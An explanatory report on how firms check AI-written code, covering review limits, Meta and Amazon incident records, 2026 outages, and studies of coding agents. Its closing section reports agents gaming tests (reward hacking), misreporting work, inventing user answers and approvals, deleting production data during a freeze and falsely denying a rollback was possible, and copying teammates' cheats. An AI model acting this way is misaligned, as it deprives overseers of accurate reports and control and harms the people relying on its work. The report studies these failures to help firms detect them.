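The limits on reading speed and knowledge do carry over, because they apply to anyone who reads code. They matter more at firms such as Meta, where the number of code changes has risen sharply, and at firms that have dismissed reviewers. A rule requiring human approval ensures only that someone clicks "approve", and that person may be the developer who gave the agent its task. In the public data that Agarwal and colleagues describe, 40% of agent-written pull requests had been examined by no one except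 that developer. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. An employer can prevent this by requiring approval from a second person, but that takes up more of reviewers' limited time.

Direct evidence from inside firms is limited. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This single anonymous account does not show how common the practice is at Amazon.

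### Why passing tests is not enough

A firm that cannot read all its code might rely on tests instead. Tests run in minutes and catch many errors, but they check only what somebody thought to test. An agent working without information about the warehouse may write code that lets customers change an address after the parcel has left. It will then probably write tests that cover only parcels that have not yet left, and these will pass despite the error.

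METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check solutions to real software problems. Because maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR scaled the AI results to match, giving a model with a 34% acceptance rate a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

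Some of those changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Such code might run without trouble but add to technical debt, the repair work a firm puts off. The share of changes that would have failed in production was therefore less than half. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again.

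METR published the study in March 2026, but it tested models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is older than the model that deleted PocketOS's data. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had more changes rejected for poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. Current models would probably do better still, so the study's exact share is out of date.

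*Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) suggests that the underlying problem remains. It examines agents' attempts to make software run faster. Of 30 such fixes that projects had merged, 18 improved performance by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could show that the fix had broken nothing but not that it had made the code faster. Measuring performance before and after would have settled the question, but reviewers asked for this in only 3% of cases.

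### AI reviewers and the faults they share

AI models can read 16,000 lines a day easily, so many teams now let them review first, and some let them review alone. Whether a second AI checker adds much depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. The chance that both miss a fault is:

**chance that both miss it = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it when the first has**

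Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of faults. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 5%. With 160 faults a day in the firm's code, the independent pair would let through two in a five-day week and the identical pair 40. Two approvals on a pull request look the same in either case. The calculation assumes honest mistakes and excludes agents that deliberately hide what they have done.

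Real AI reviewers fall between these extremes, and they can miss far more than 5%. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 texts and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had AI models review them. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If the two models' misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54.

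A second review still helped more when it came from a different model. After Claude's first review found 56 errors, a second Claude review found eight more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. The difference between the models may not fully explain this, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The comparison also used one of the better sets of runs. Across all sets, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Only a third of the material was code, all of it was in Korean, and an automatic matching program decided which errors a reviewer had found. The experiment is better evidence that AI reviewers miss the same errors than of how many they miss at a typical firm.

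Open-source teams often miss the benefit of having a different model review AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

Shared errors also appear when agents write programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write many versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, using different models and programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the errors were independent. The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which programs by 27 human programmers also failed together more often than chance would explain.

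Combining versions still cut failures by about two thirds. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131, and most of the groups never failed. But a firm that assumed the versions' errors were independent would have expected far fewer failures, less than one in a million inputs for a typical group.

The case for AI review is similar. It finds some faults within minutes, in code that people might never read. According to one source that Agarwal and colleagues collected, CodeRabbit's reviewer caught about 82% of planted bugs, a much higher rate than in Song's experiment. According to another, automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under heavy load. In the survey on review costs, 18 of the 200 practitioners who described changes in their practice used AI to help with review, for example to clear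 common problems first so people could concentrate on design and risk.

AI reviewers also create work. In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made and 56.5% of those that people made. The AI suggestions they adopted made the code longer and more complex on average. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often misclassify correct code as failing its requirements. In Song's main comparison, only about three in ten of either model's findings matched an error Song had planted, although some of the others may also have been real faults. Someone has to read the false alarms, and at the firm in the example that person already has twice as much code as they can review.

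A written specification of what the software must do lets a reviewer check the code against more than its author's reading of the task. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that people should write the specification, because AI-written tests and reviews tend to repeat the misunderstandings of the model that wrote the code. It cites a company trial in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when the reviewer worked from specifications written by people. The trial measured how many suggestions developers adopted, not how many faults the reviewer caught. Specifications also have gaps, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures their versions shared to difficult or ambiguous passages. If the shop's specification says only that customers may correct their address, two AI reviewers can agree that the code is right even though it still sends parcels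 to the old address.

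## What firms' records show about output, outages and repair work

Some faults that reviewers miss cause outages, lost sales and security breaches. Large firms log these incidents and count their code changes, so their records could show whether AI has made their software less reliable, but they rarely publish those records. The most detailed evidence comes from internal Meta and Amazon documents that journalists obtained.

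### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives met at his Hawaii compound and planned an "AI native" Meta. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise it. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed the plan, called Project OT for "Organization Transformation", in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). She used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviewed more than 20 people, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026).

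Meta executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. The company planned to lay some people off, move others to new units, close open positions and push out those it considered poor performers. It would do this in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive projected cuts at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta shed about a quarter of its staff.

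Meta had already tried smaller teams in a pilot where five "pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer, built prototypes in four weeks instead of following a six-month planning cycle, TechSpot reports. An internal playbook then proposed replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five "builders". At least 11 units had adopted pods by June, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

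On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second wave of layoffs, due in November. Meta still carried out the first wave the next day, cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt by then, partly because Meta was recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. Internal data also suggested that agents were not delivering the expected productivity gains. Arise News' *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reports that Meta had not yet decided how many people would lose their jobs in the second wave when it was dropped.

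Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work, such as producing training data for AI. It said that a 60% cut was the most drastic scenario for some teams and that several major units were excluded. It also said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce or assumed it would carry out every scenario. In July, Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected, but that he expected improvement within three to six months.

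### Output and incidents at Meta

Reuters obtained four figures comparing Meta's output and incidents with a year earlier. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave the two output figures in an internal post in early June, and the two incident figures come from other internal posts (Cornelißen, 2026, *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* ["220 percent more code, 36 percent more features"]). Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

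Only the percentage changes are public, so the starting values in this table are invented. The last four rows are calculated from the first four, and their percentages would be the same with any starting values.

| | Year earlier | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 10,000 | 32,000 | +220% |
| New or improved features that reached users | 1,000 | 1,360 | +36% |
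| Major technical and security incidents | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Hours staff spent responding to incidents | 1,000 | 1,700 | +70% |
| Incidents per 1,000 code changes | 10 | 4.4 | −56% |
| Incidents per 100 features | 10 | 10.3 | +3% |
| Hours per incident | 10 | 12.1 | +21% |
| Hours on incidents per 100 features | 100 | 125 | +25% |

Meta's incidents per code change fell by 56%, but it had slightly more incidents for each feature it delivered and spent longer dealing with each incident. Incidents per feature is the more useful ratio for judging what Meta gained from agents, because customers use features, and a firm can multiply its code changes without giving anyone a better product.

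The fall in incidents per change could reflect a larger share of routine changes rather than safer code. Suppose that half of the 10,000 earlier changes were routine and caused five incidents, while the other half were risky and caused 95. A year later, the firm makes 27,000 routine changes, which cause 40 incidents, and 5,000 risky ones, which cause 100. Each kind of change has become more likely to cause an incident, yet incidents per change have fallen by 56% because all the extra changes are routine.

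The figures also cover different systems. The 220% refers to internal platforms and infrastructure, the 36% to features for users, and the incident figures apparently to the whole company. Cornelißen concludes that much of the extra code was held up before it reached users. Some of it probably was, but many infrastructure changes are never meant to become features. Moving a database to cheaper servers, for example, may save money without users noticing. The figures may also cover different periods, since the published accounts give no months for the incident figures.

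Meta's staff use their term for incidents to cover everything from planned migrations to a complete outage, according to a company podcast (Meta, 2026). The 40% figure covers only major incidents, but it could rise if staff became stricter about what they call major. The 70% figure measures employees' time, so it could rise if more people joined each response, even if the outages didn't get longer.

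### Staff losses in the same months

Meta's infrastructure and product teams also lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling, on top of the layoffs, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. Some were experienced engineers whose knowledge of their systems the teams could not replace. TechSpot gives a lower total, reporting that transfers and layoffs together had shrunk some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that the new unit had 6,500 people and that even Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious".

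These losses could explain part of every figure except the growth in code. A team with fewer engineers would probably ship fewer features and miss more faults. It would also take longer to repair a system whose best engineer had just left. If repair time was still up 70% after a tenth of the workforce had gone, the average remaining employee was spending 89% more time on incidents than a year earlier.

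But some of the trouble started before the layoffs. In March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" linked to the growth of AI-generated code. In April, an internal post said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Bosworth's post came about two weeks after the May layoffs, so unless his figures cover a very short period, the layoffs had little time to affect them. The transfers may have had more time to do so. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, says the upheaval in Meta's engineering culture began around April.

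Orosz also reports that Meta pressed its engineers to use AI all the time, which may have inflated the number of code changes by encouraging engineers to make unnecessary ones. Meta may also have been unusually prone to incidents, because in 2022 Orosz had found "shockingly little" automated testing and documentation there compared with other large technology companies. A firm with thorough tests might have fewer incidents from the same increase in code.

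In June, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House, by asking Meta's AI support bot to change the accounts' email addresses. Meta had let the bot change account details without checking who was asking. This was a serious failure of an AI product, but it is not evidence about AI-written code, because human developers could have made the same mistake.

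Cornelißen credits Meta with spotting the problem in its own data and cancelling the second wave in time. That is possible, but Bosworth published his figures after the cancellation. Employee anger is an equally plausible reason, since favourable responses in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55%.

### Amazon's outage of December 2025

Amazon's outages raise the narrower question of whether an AI tool caused a particular failure. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost the service for 13 hours. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* attributes this account to a February report in the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter.

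Amazon confirmed the outage but called it "user error" and blamed misconfigured access controls. The failure affected one service, the spending tracker AWS Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China. In a statement to the Financial Times, quoted by The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company received no customer inquiries about the outage, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*.

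Both accounts can be true. At PocketOS, too, the agent deleted the data using a token with excessive permissions. Amazon also said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", because the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. That is true, but AI's involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer with the same permissions would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no counts.

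Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about whether there was a second AWS outage. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests something did go wrong, perhaps in a system that customers do not use.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon then called a large group of engineers to a meeting about them. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note also mentioned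 new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Nolan writes that, according to CNBC, someone had deleted the reference to AI's role before the meeting.

Amazon told Nolan that this was a regular weekly meeting and that only one of the incidents had involved AI. It said the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. But in its own correction, summarised in Particle News' *Amazon imposes 90-day code safety reset after retail outages*, Amazon attributed the incident to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It is hard to call that unrelated to AI. An engineer reading the page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed how old the page was.

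Amazon also said none of the incidents involved AI-written code. This is compatible with the briefing note, because an engineer can make an "AI-assisted" change by typing the code by hand on an agent's advice. A company that tracks only which lines an AI wrote would record such a change as human work.

The press has published estimates of the damage for two days:

- **2 March.** Customers saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders and its website produced about 1.6 million errors. An internal review named Q, one of Amazon's AI tools, as a primary contributor, according to Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*.
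- **5 March.** Orders in North America fell by 99%, and Amazon lost about 6.3 million of them, according to AllMind AI's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of press coverage.

Only the first of these outages has a reported link to Q, and it accounts for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. The order estimates are a poor guide to lost revenue, since many customers probably came back and ordered later. Amazon responded with a 90-day programme of stricter controls, including a rule that two people must review code changes to its most important systems.

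Job cuts make it harder to isolate the effect of AI tools at Amazon, as they do at Meta. Several engineers said that cuts had left their units with more "Sev2" incidents each day, which need a rapid response to prevent an outage, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. If they are right, the company could have had more incidents even without AI tools.

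### Surveys and comparisons across firms

In July and August 2026, Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with critical software and complex codebases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of their organisations had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the six months before the survey.

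That figure sounds worse than it is, because a firm needs only one incident to be counted. If each AI-written change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an incident, a firm that made 1,700 such changes in six months would have an 82% chance of at least one. Almost every large company would presumably also report an incident linked to human-written code if asked. The survey shows that incidents linked to AI-written code are widespread, but it cannot show that AI-written code causes more incidents than human-written code.

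In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said that their release cycles were no faster than before AI. The leaders surveyed estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. AI can also hinder repairs, since 93% said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. These are managers' estimates, with no measurement from before AI for comparison, and Undo has a commercial interest in reporting long debugging hours because its products are meant to reduce them.

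In a December 2025 report on 470 open-source pull requests, CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones, with averages of 10.83 and 6.45 per pull request. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if customers worry about AI-written code.

A more important weakness is that the comparison counts issues per pull request. Woodruff (2026) says in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that AI-written pull requests are often several times larger than human ones. If the AI-written ones in CodeRabbit's sample were 1.7 times as long, they contained no more issues per line than the human-written ones. An issue also may not lead to an incident, because someone may fix it before release or it may never affect a user. The models that wrote the code are at least a year old.

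DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, is the nearest thing to an independent source. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate their faults. DORA surveys software practitioners and estimates how their answers change when AI adoption rises by 25% (*Impact of Generative AI in Software Development*, 2025). Its 2025 research linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery, according to Woodruff. This broadly agrees with Meta's figures, which show more features and more incidents. But a survey cannot separate the effect of AI from other differences between the teams that adopt it and those that do not.

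Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports a much larger effect. Its study of about 22,000 developers found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. Incidents per month rose by 57.9%, according to Beyond Runtime's *The metrics your manager is watching while you ship PRs*. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if both were calculated from the same totals, pull requests would have fallen by 54%, yet the same report shows record output. Faros may have averaged the ratio across teams, in which case a few small teams with many incidents could have raised it sharply.

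Incidents per change more than tripled in Faros's data but fell by more than half at Meta, so a firm has no reliable industry figure to use in its plans. The results for total incidents are more consistent, with increases of 40% at Meta and 57.9% in Faros's data.

### The outages of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all US departures for more than four hours. Microsoft's Outlook had already been down for most of the day, and Teams was down for businesses worldwide. Chase, United Airlines and the business software company Workday had outages over the following days. Woodruff counted seven organisations with major outages in five days.

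Tim Allen, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, blamed the outages on the hype around AI, while many people suspected a cyberattack. Allen (2026) argues in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* that executives have made bad decisions because they believe too much in AI, that governments have weakened their security for the same reason, and that engineers are losing their sharpness. He includes himself, and admits that he has approved code he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

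Microsoft's preliminary report, which Woodruff summarises, gives a detailed explanation of its own outage:

1. In July, Microsoft released a fix for the gateway servers that handle traffic to Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that could make the servers lock up under a certain type of load.
2. The bug did no harm for more than three months, because that load never occurred.
3. On the day of the outage, Teams traffic switched to a gateway that it shared with Exchange, Microsoft's email system. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason.
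4. US traffic reached its daily peak and servers began to lock up. The traffic system moved users to the servers that still worked, which overloaded those as well.
5. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

Engineers could not fix this with a rollback, because the faulty change was months old. Microsoft said it had found no sign of an attack and that AI agents were not involved in the outage. Woodruff infers from this that AI-written code did not cause it. The statement, as he reports it, does not rule out that a developer wrote the July fix with some help from AI, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

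The FAA said that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed its telecommunications network and made old equipment unstable. It had no indication of an attack and was still investigating the root cause days later. Until it identifies what sent the attempts, it cannot rule out faulty software, whether written by people or AI. But AI isn't needed to explain why ageing equipment failed under heavy traffic.

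The public evidence therefore does not support the claim that AI caused these outages, and in Microsoft's case it suggests that AI was not the cause. Allen's argument is harder to test because it concerns AI's indirect effects. For example, Microsoft might have found the bug sooner if its engineers had been more numerous or more in practice. To support this, he would need to show that Microsoft had cut staff who maintained the gateway, or that its reviews of such changes had become less careful. Outages at several organisations in the same week are not enough evidence, especially since the two that explained their outages gave unrelated causes.

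Woodruff uses AI coding tools himself and accepts that nobody can point to a November outage that AI-written code caused. But he argues that if people who reviewed their code in the traditional way missed a bug like Microsoft's for three months, firms will miss more such bugs as they release more code that nobody has read properly. He cites a tracker of major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. It lists 63 outages since 2020, most of which began with a change. Nineteen happened in 2026, by mid-November, compared with an average of about seven a year before that. The rise fits his argument, but it could also reflect greater demand on these companies' systems or a more thorough record of recent outages.

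### Records that would settle the cause

To learn whether AI-written code causes more incidents, a firm would need to record who or what wrote each change, whether AI gave advice on it, who reviewed it, and which system it affected, then trace each incident to the change that triggered it. Monthly totals are not enough because a bug can cause an incident months after it enters production. The bug behind Microsoft's outage entered production in July but would have appeared in the figures for November.

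Large companies already have much of this information. Anthropic traces merged code to Claude, and Amazon reviews its incidents through its Correction of Error process. Meta has a system that scores code changes by their risk of causing an incident. In 2024 the system let Meta merge more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period when it would previously have frozen its code. Meta could use these scores to compare AI-written and human-written changes of similar risk, which would remove much of the distortion from routine changes. It could also compare teams that adopted agents and kept their staff with teams that adopted agents and lost staff.

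Even a careful comparison of this kind could mislead if developers give agents the easier tasks. A trial would be more convincing. The firm would choose at random which teams get agents, leave staffing unchanged, and count incidents in both groups for long enough to catch bugs that take months to appear.

Such a trial would have to be large, because major incidents are rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 human-written changes cause one, and the true figure for AI-written changes is 14. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a firm would need about 118,000 changes in each group, and more if some teams are much more careful than others. Meta could probably reach that number within months, but a company the size of PocketOS never would. It could use agents for years without learning from its own incidents whether they are safer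 than the developers they replaced.

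## When AI agents cheat, misreport or copy each other's shortcuts

A firm's incident records include only the faults that somebody noticed. Firms notice many of these faults through failed tests and agents' summaries of their own work, but agents sometimes make test results and summaries look better than they should.

### Four behaviours

Suppose someone asks an agent to stop the online shop's customers from changing the delivery address after a parcel has shipped, and one test keeps failing. The table shows four ways the agent could go wrong.

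| Behaviour | Example at the shop | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test, also called reward hacking | The agent writes code that recognises the order number in the test and returns the expected answer | Reading the code, or running a test the agent has not seen |
| Reporting work it has not done | The agent writes that all tests pass, but it never ran them | Comparing the summary with the log of commands |
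| Acting beyond permission | The agent finds an access token that nobody gave it and edits the warehouse's live records | The access log of the live system |
| Persuading a person | The agent asks a manager to approve the change and gives a misleading reason | Checking the reason independently |

An agent can do several of these things in one task. Misreporting can also become persuasion, which here means approaching a person to get an approval or action the agent needs. For example, a false report that "all tests pass" makes a reviewer more likely to approve a change.

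### How training can reward a shortcut

AI developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that AI developers must design these tasks carefully, because a model can settle on an unintended solution that scores well.

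Suppose the grader only runs a set of tests. In 1,000 attempts at a task, the model solves the problem properly 90 times and games the tests ten times. All 100 of these attempts get full marks, so a tenth of the successes that training reinforces are shortcuts. On a harder task, the model might game the tests ten times without ever solving the problem, and training would then reinforce only shortcuts.

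Misreporting can arise in the same way. If a grader reads the agent's summary but cannot see which commands it ran, "all tests pass" will probably score higher than "I did not run the tests", whether or not the tests passed. The model can learn to make such claims because they scored well, without any plan to deceive.

The firm then runs its own tests on code from an agent with these habits. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents visible tests of single features and withholds tests that combine those features, as customers would. At the shop, the visible tests might cover changing an address and cancelling an order, while a hidden test does both to the same order. An agent that passes only the visible tests may have gamed them or made an honest mistake, but the customer's parcel goes astray in either case.

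### Models that learn what their grader wants

Some models appear to go further and learn to work out what their grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research, describes a way to tell the two apart.

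Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

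| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed whatever it believed the grader rewarded. Its written reasoning often stated this choice, so a misunderstanding of the promise does not explain the result. Højmark and colleagues also compared an ordinary open model with a version trained in reward hacking. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the other version's by 86.

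These results do not show how the models that firms buy would behave, since developers normally add safety training before release. o3 is also old by now, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But a firm's own performance measures could play the same role as the grader. If the firm judges its agents by how many customer complaints they close, such a model might close complaints without fixing the problem.

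### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to production, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

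When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback would not work. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. He suspected that the agent had either invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he could have given up and lost the data permanently.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had been working in development when it deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating the development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started building a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without touching live code. These changes suggest that the freeze was only an instruction to the agent and did not block its access. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's statement about lost data.

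### What an agent's confession is worth

The agent also wrote Lemkin an apology, calling the incident "a catastrophic failure on my part". It wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, ignored an instruction to wait for human approval, and panicked when its database queries came back empty.

Lemkin could check the first two statements against the record because they describe actions. The third describes a motive, and the agent's generated text is weak evidence of that, as it was at PocketOS. Lemkin's agent had also been wrong about the rollback.

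Models' denials are no more reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models had to find hidden codes in simulated computer systems without breaking set rules. Every model examined tried to cheat in some runs. When the testers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive.

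An agent's admission can still save an investigator time by pointing to the right commands. But to find out what happened, a firm needs a log that the agent did not write, and even a complete log may not show why it happened.

### Cheating rates in tests

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports the full range in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

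| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts acting beyond permission and incomplete reporting as cheating, as well as gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

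The differences between models with adjacent rankings are uncertain. For example, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. A firm could encounter much of that gap without changing supplier, because one Google model is at 8.0% and another is at 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

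None of these rates measures ordinary work, although Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary. A scenario can test for cheating only if it offers a tempting way to cheat, and most developers' requests probably don't. Rates also vary widely between tests. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time on an early version of another set of tasks, a figure that MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) repeats.

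A good score on one test may not carry over to another. GPT-6.2 Astra did best in Gray Swan's table, but its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, attempted forbidden attacks in simulated exercises more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will act at work.

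### Misreporting in real coding sessions

Transcripts of real work avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 coding sessions examined by the AI research group Transluce. Some came from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's own staff. An AI model judged each session, and a second model challenged any verdict that the agent's behaviour was severe, meaning blatant or seriously harmful.

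| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating what the agent had done or checked | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening a review or check without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in which an agent had to ask a user 16 questions about a planned product and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned nothing each time. The agent invented the answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user, who had never seen a question, wrote back in confusion. Other agents in the paper claimed a review had passed before it finished, or made up a person's approval.

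A firm that runs 200 sessions a day would have between three and four severe overstatements daily at the public rate, but only one every five days at Transluce's own rate. Zhang does not establish why the rates differ so much, but the two groups probably had different tasks, models and review rules. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, perhaps because that user had given the agents unusually explicit rules. These figures are better evidence that the behaviour occurs in ordinary use than of how often a particular firm should expect it.

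### How cheating spreads between agents

Firms increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether one agent's cheating makes others cheat.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, instead of submitting correct code that failed the test or reporting the fault.

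Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which was automatically labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Some problems are easier to cheat on, so teams working on those would have had more cheats to see. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record showed.

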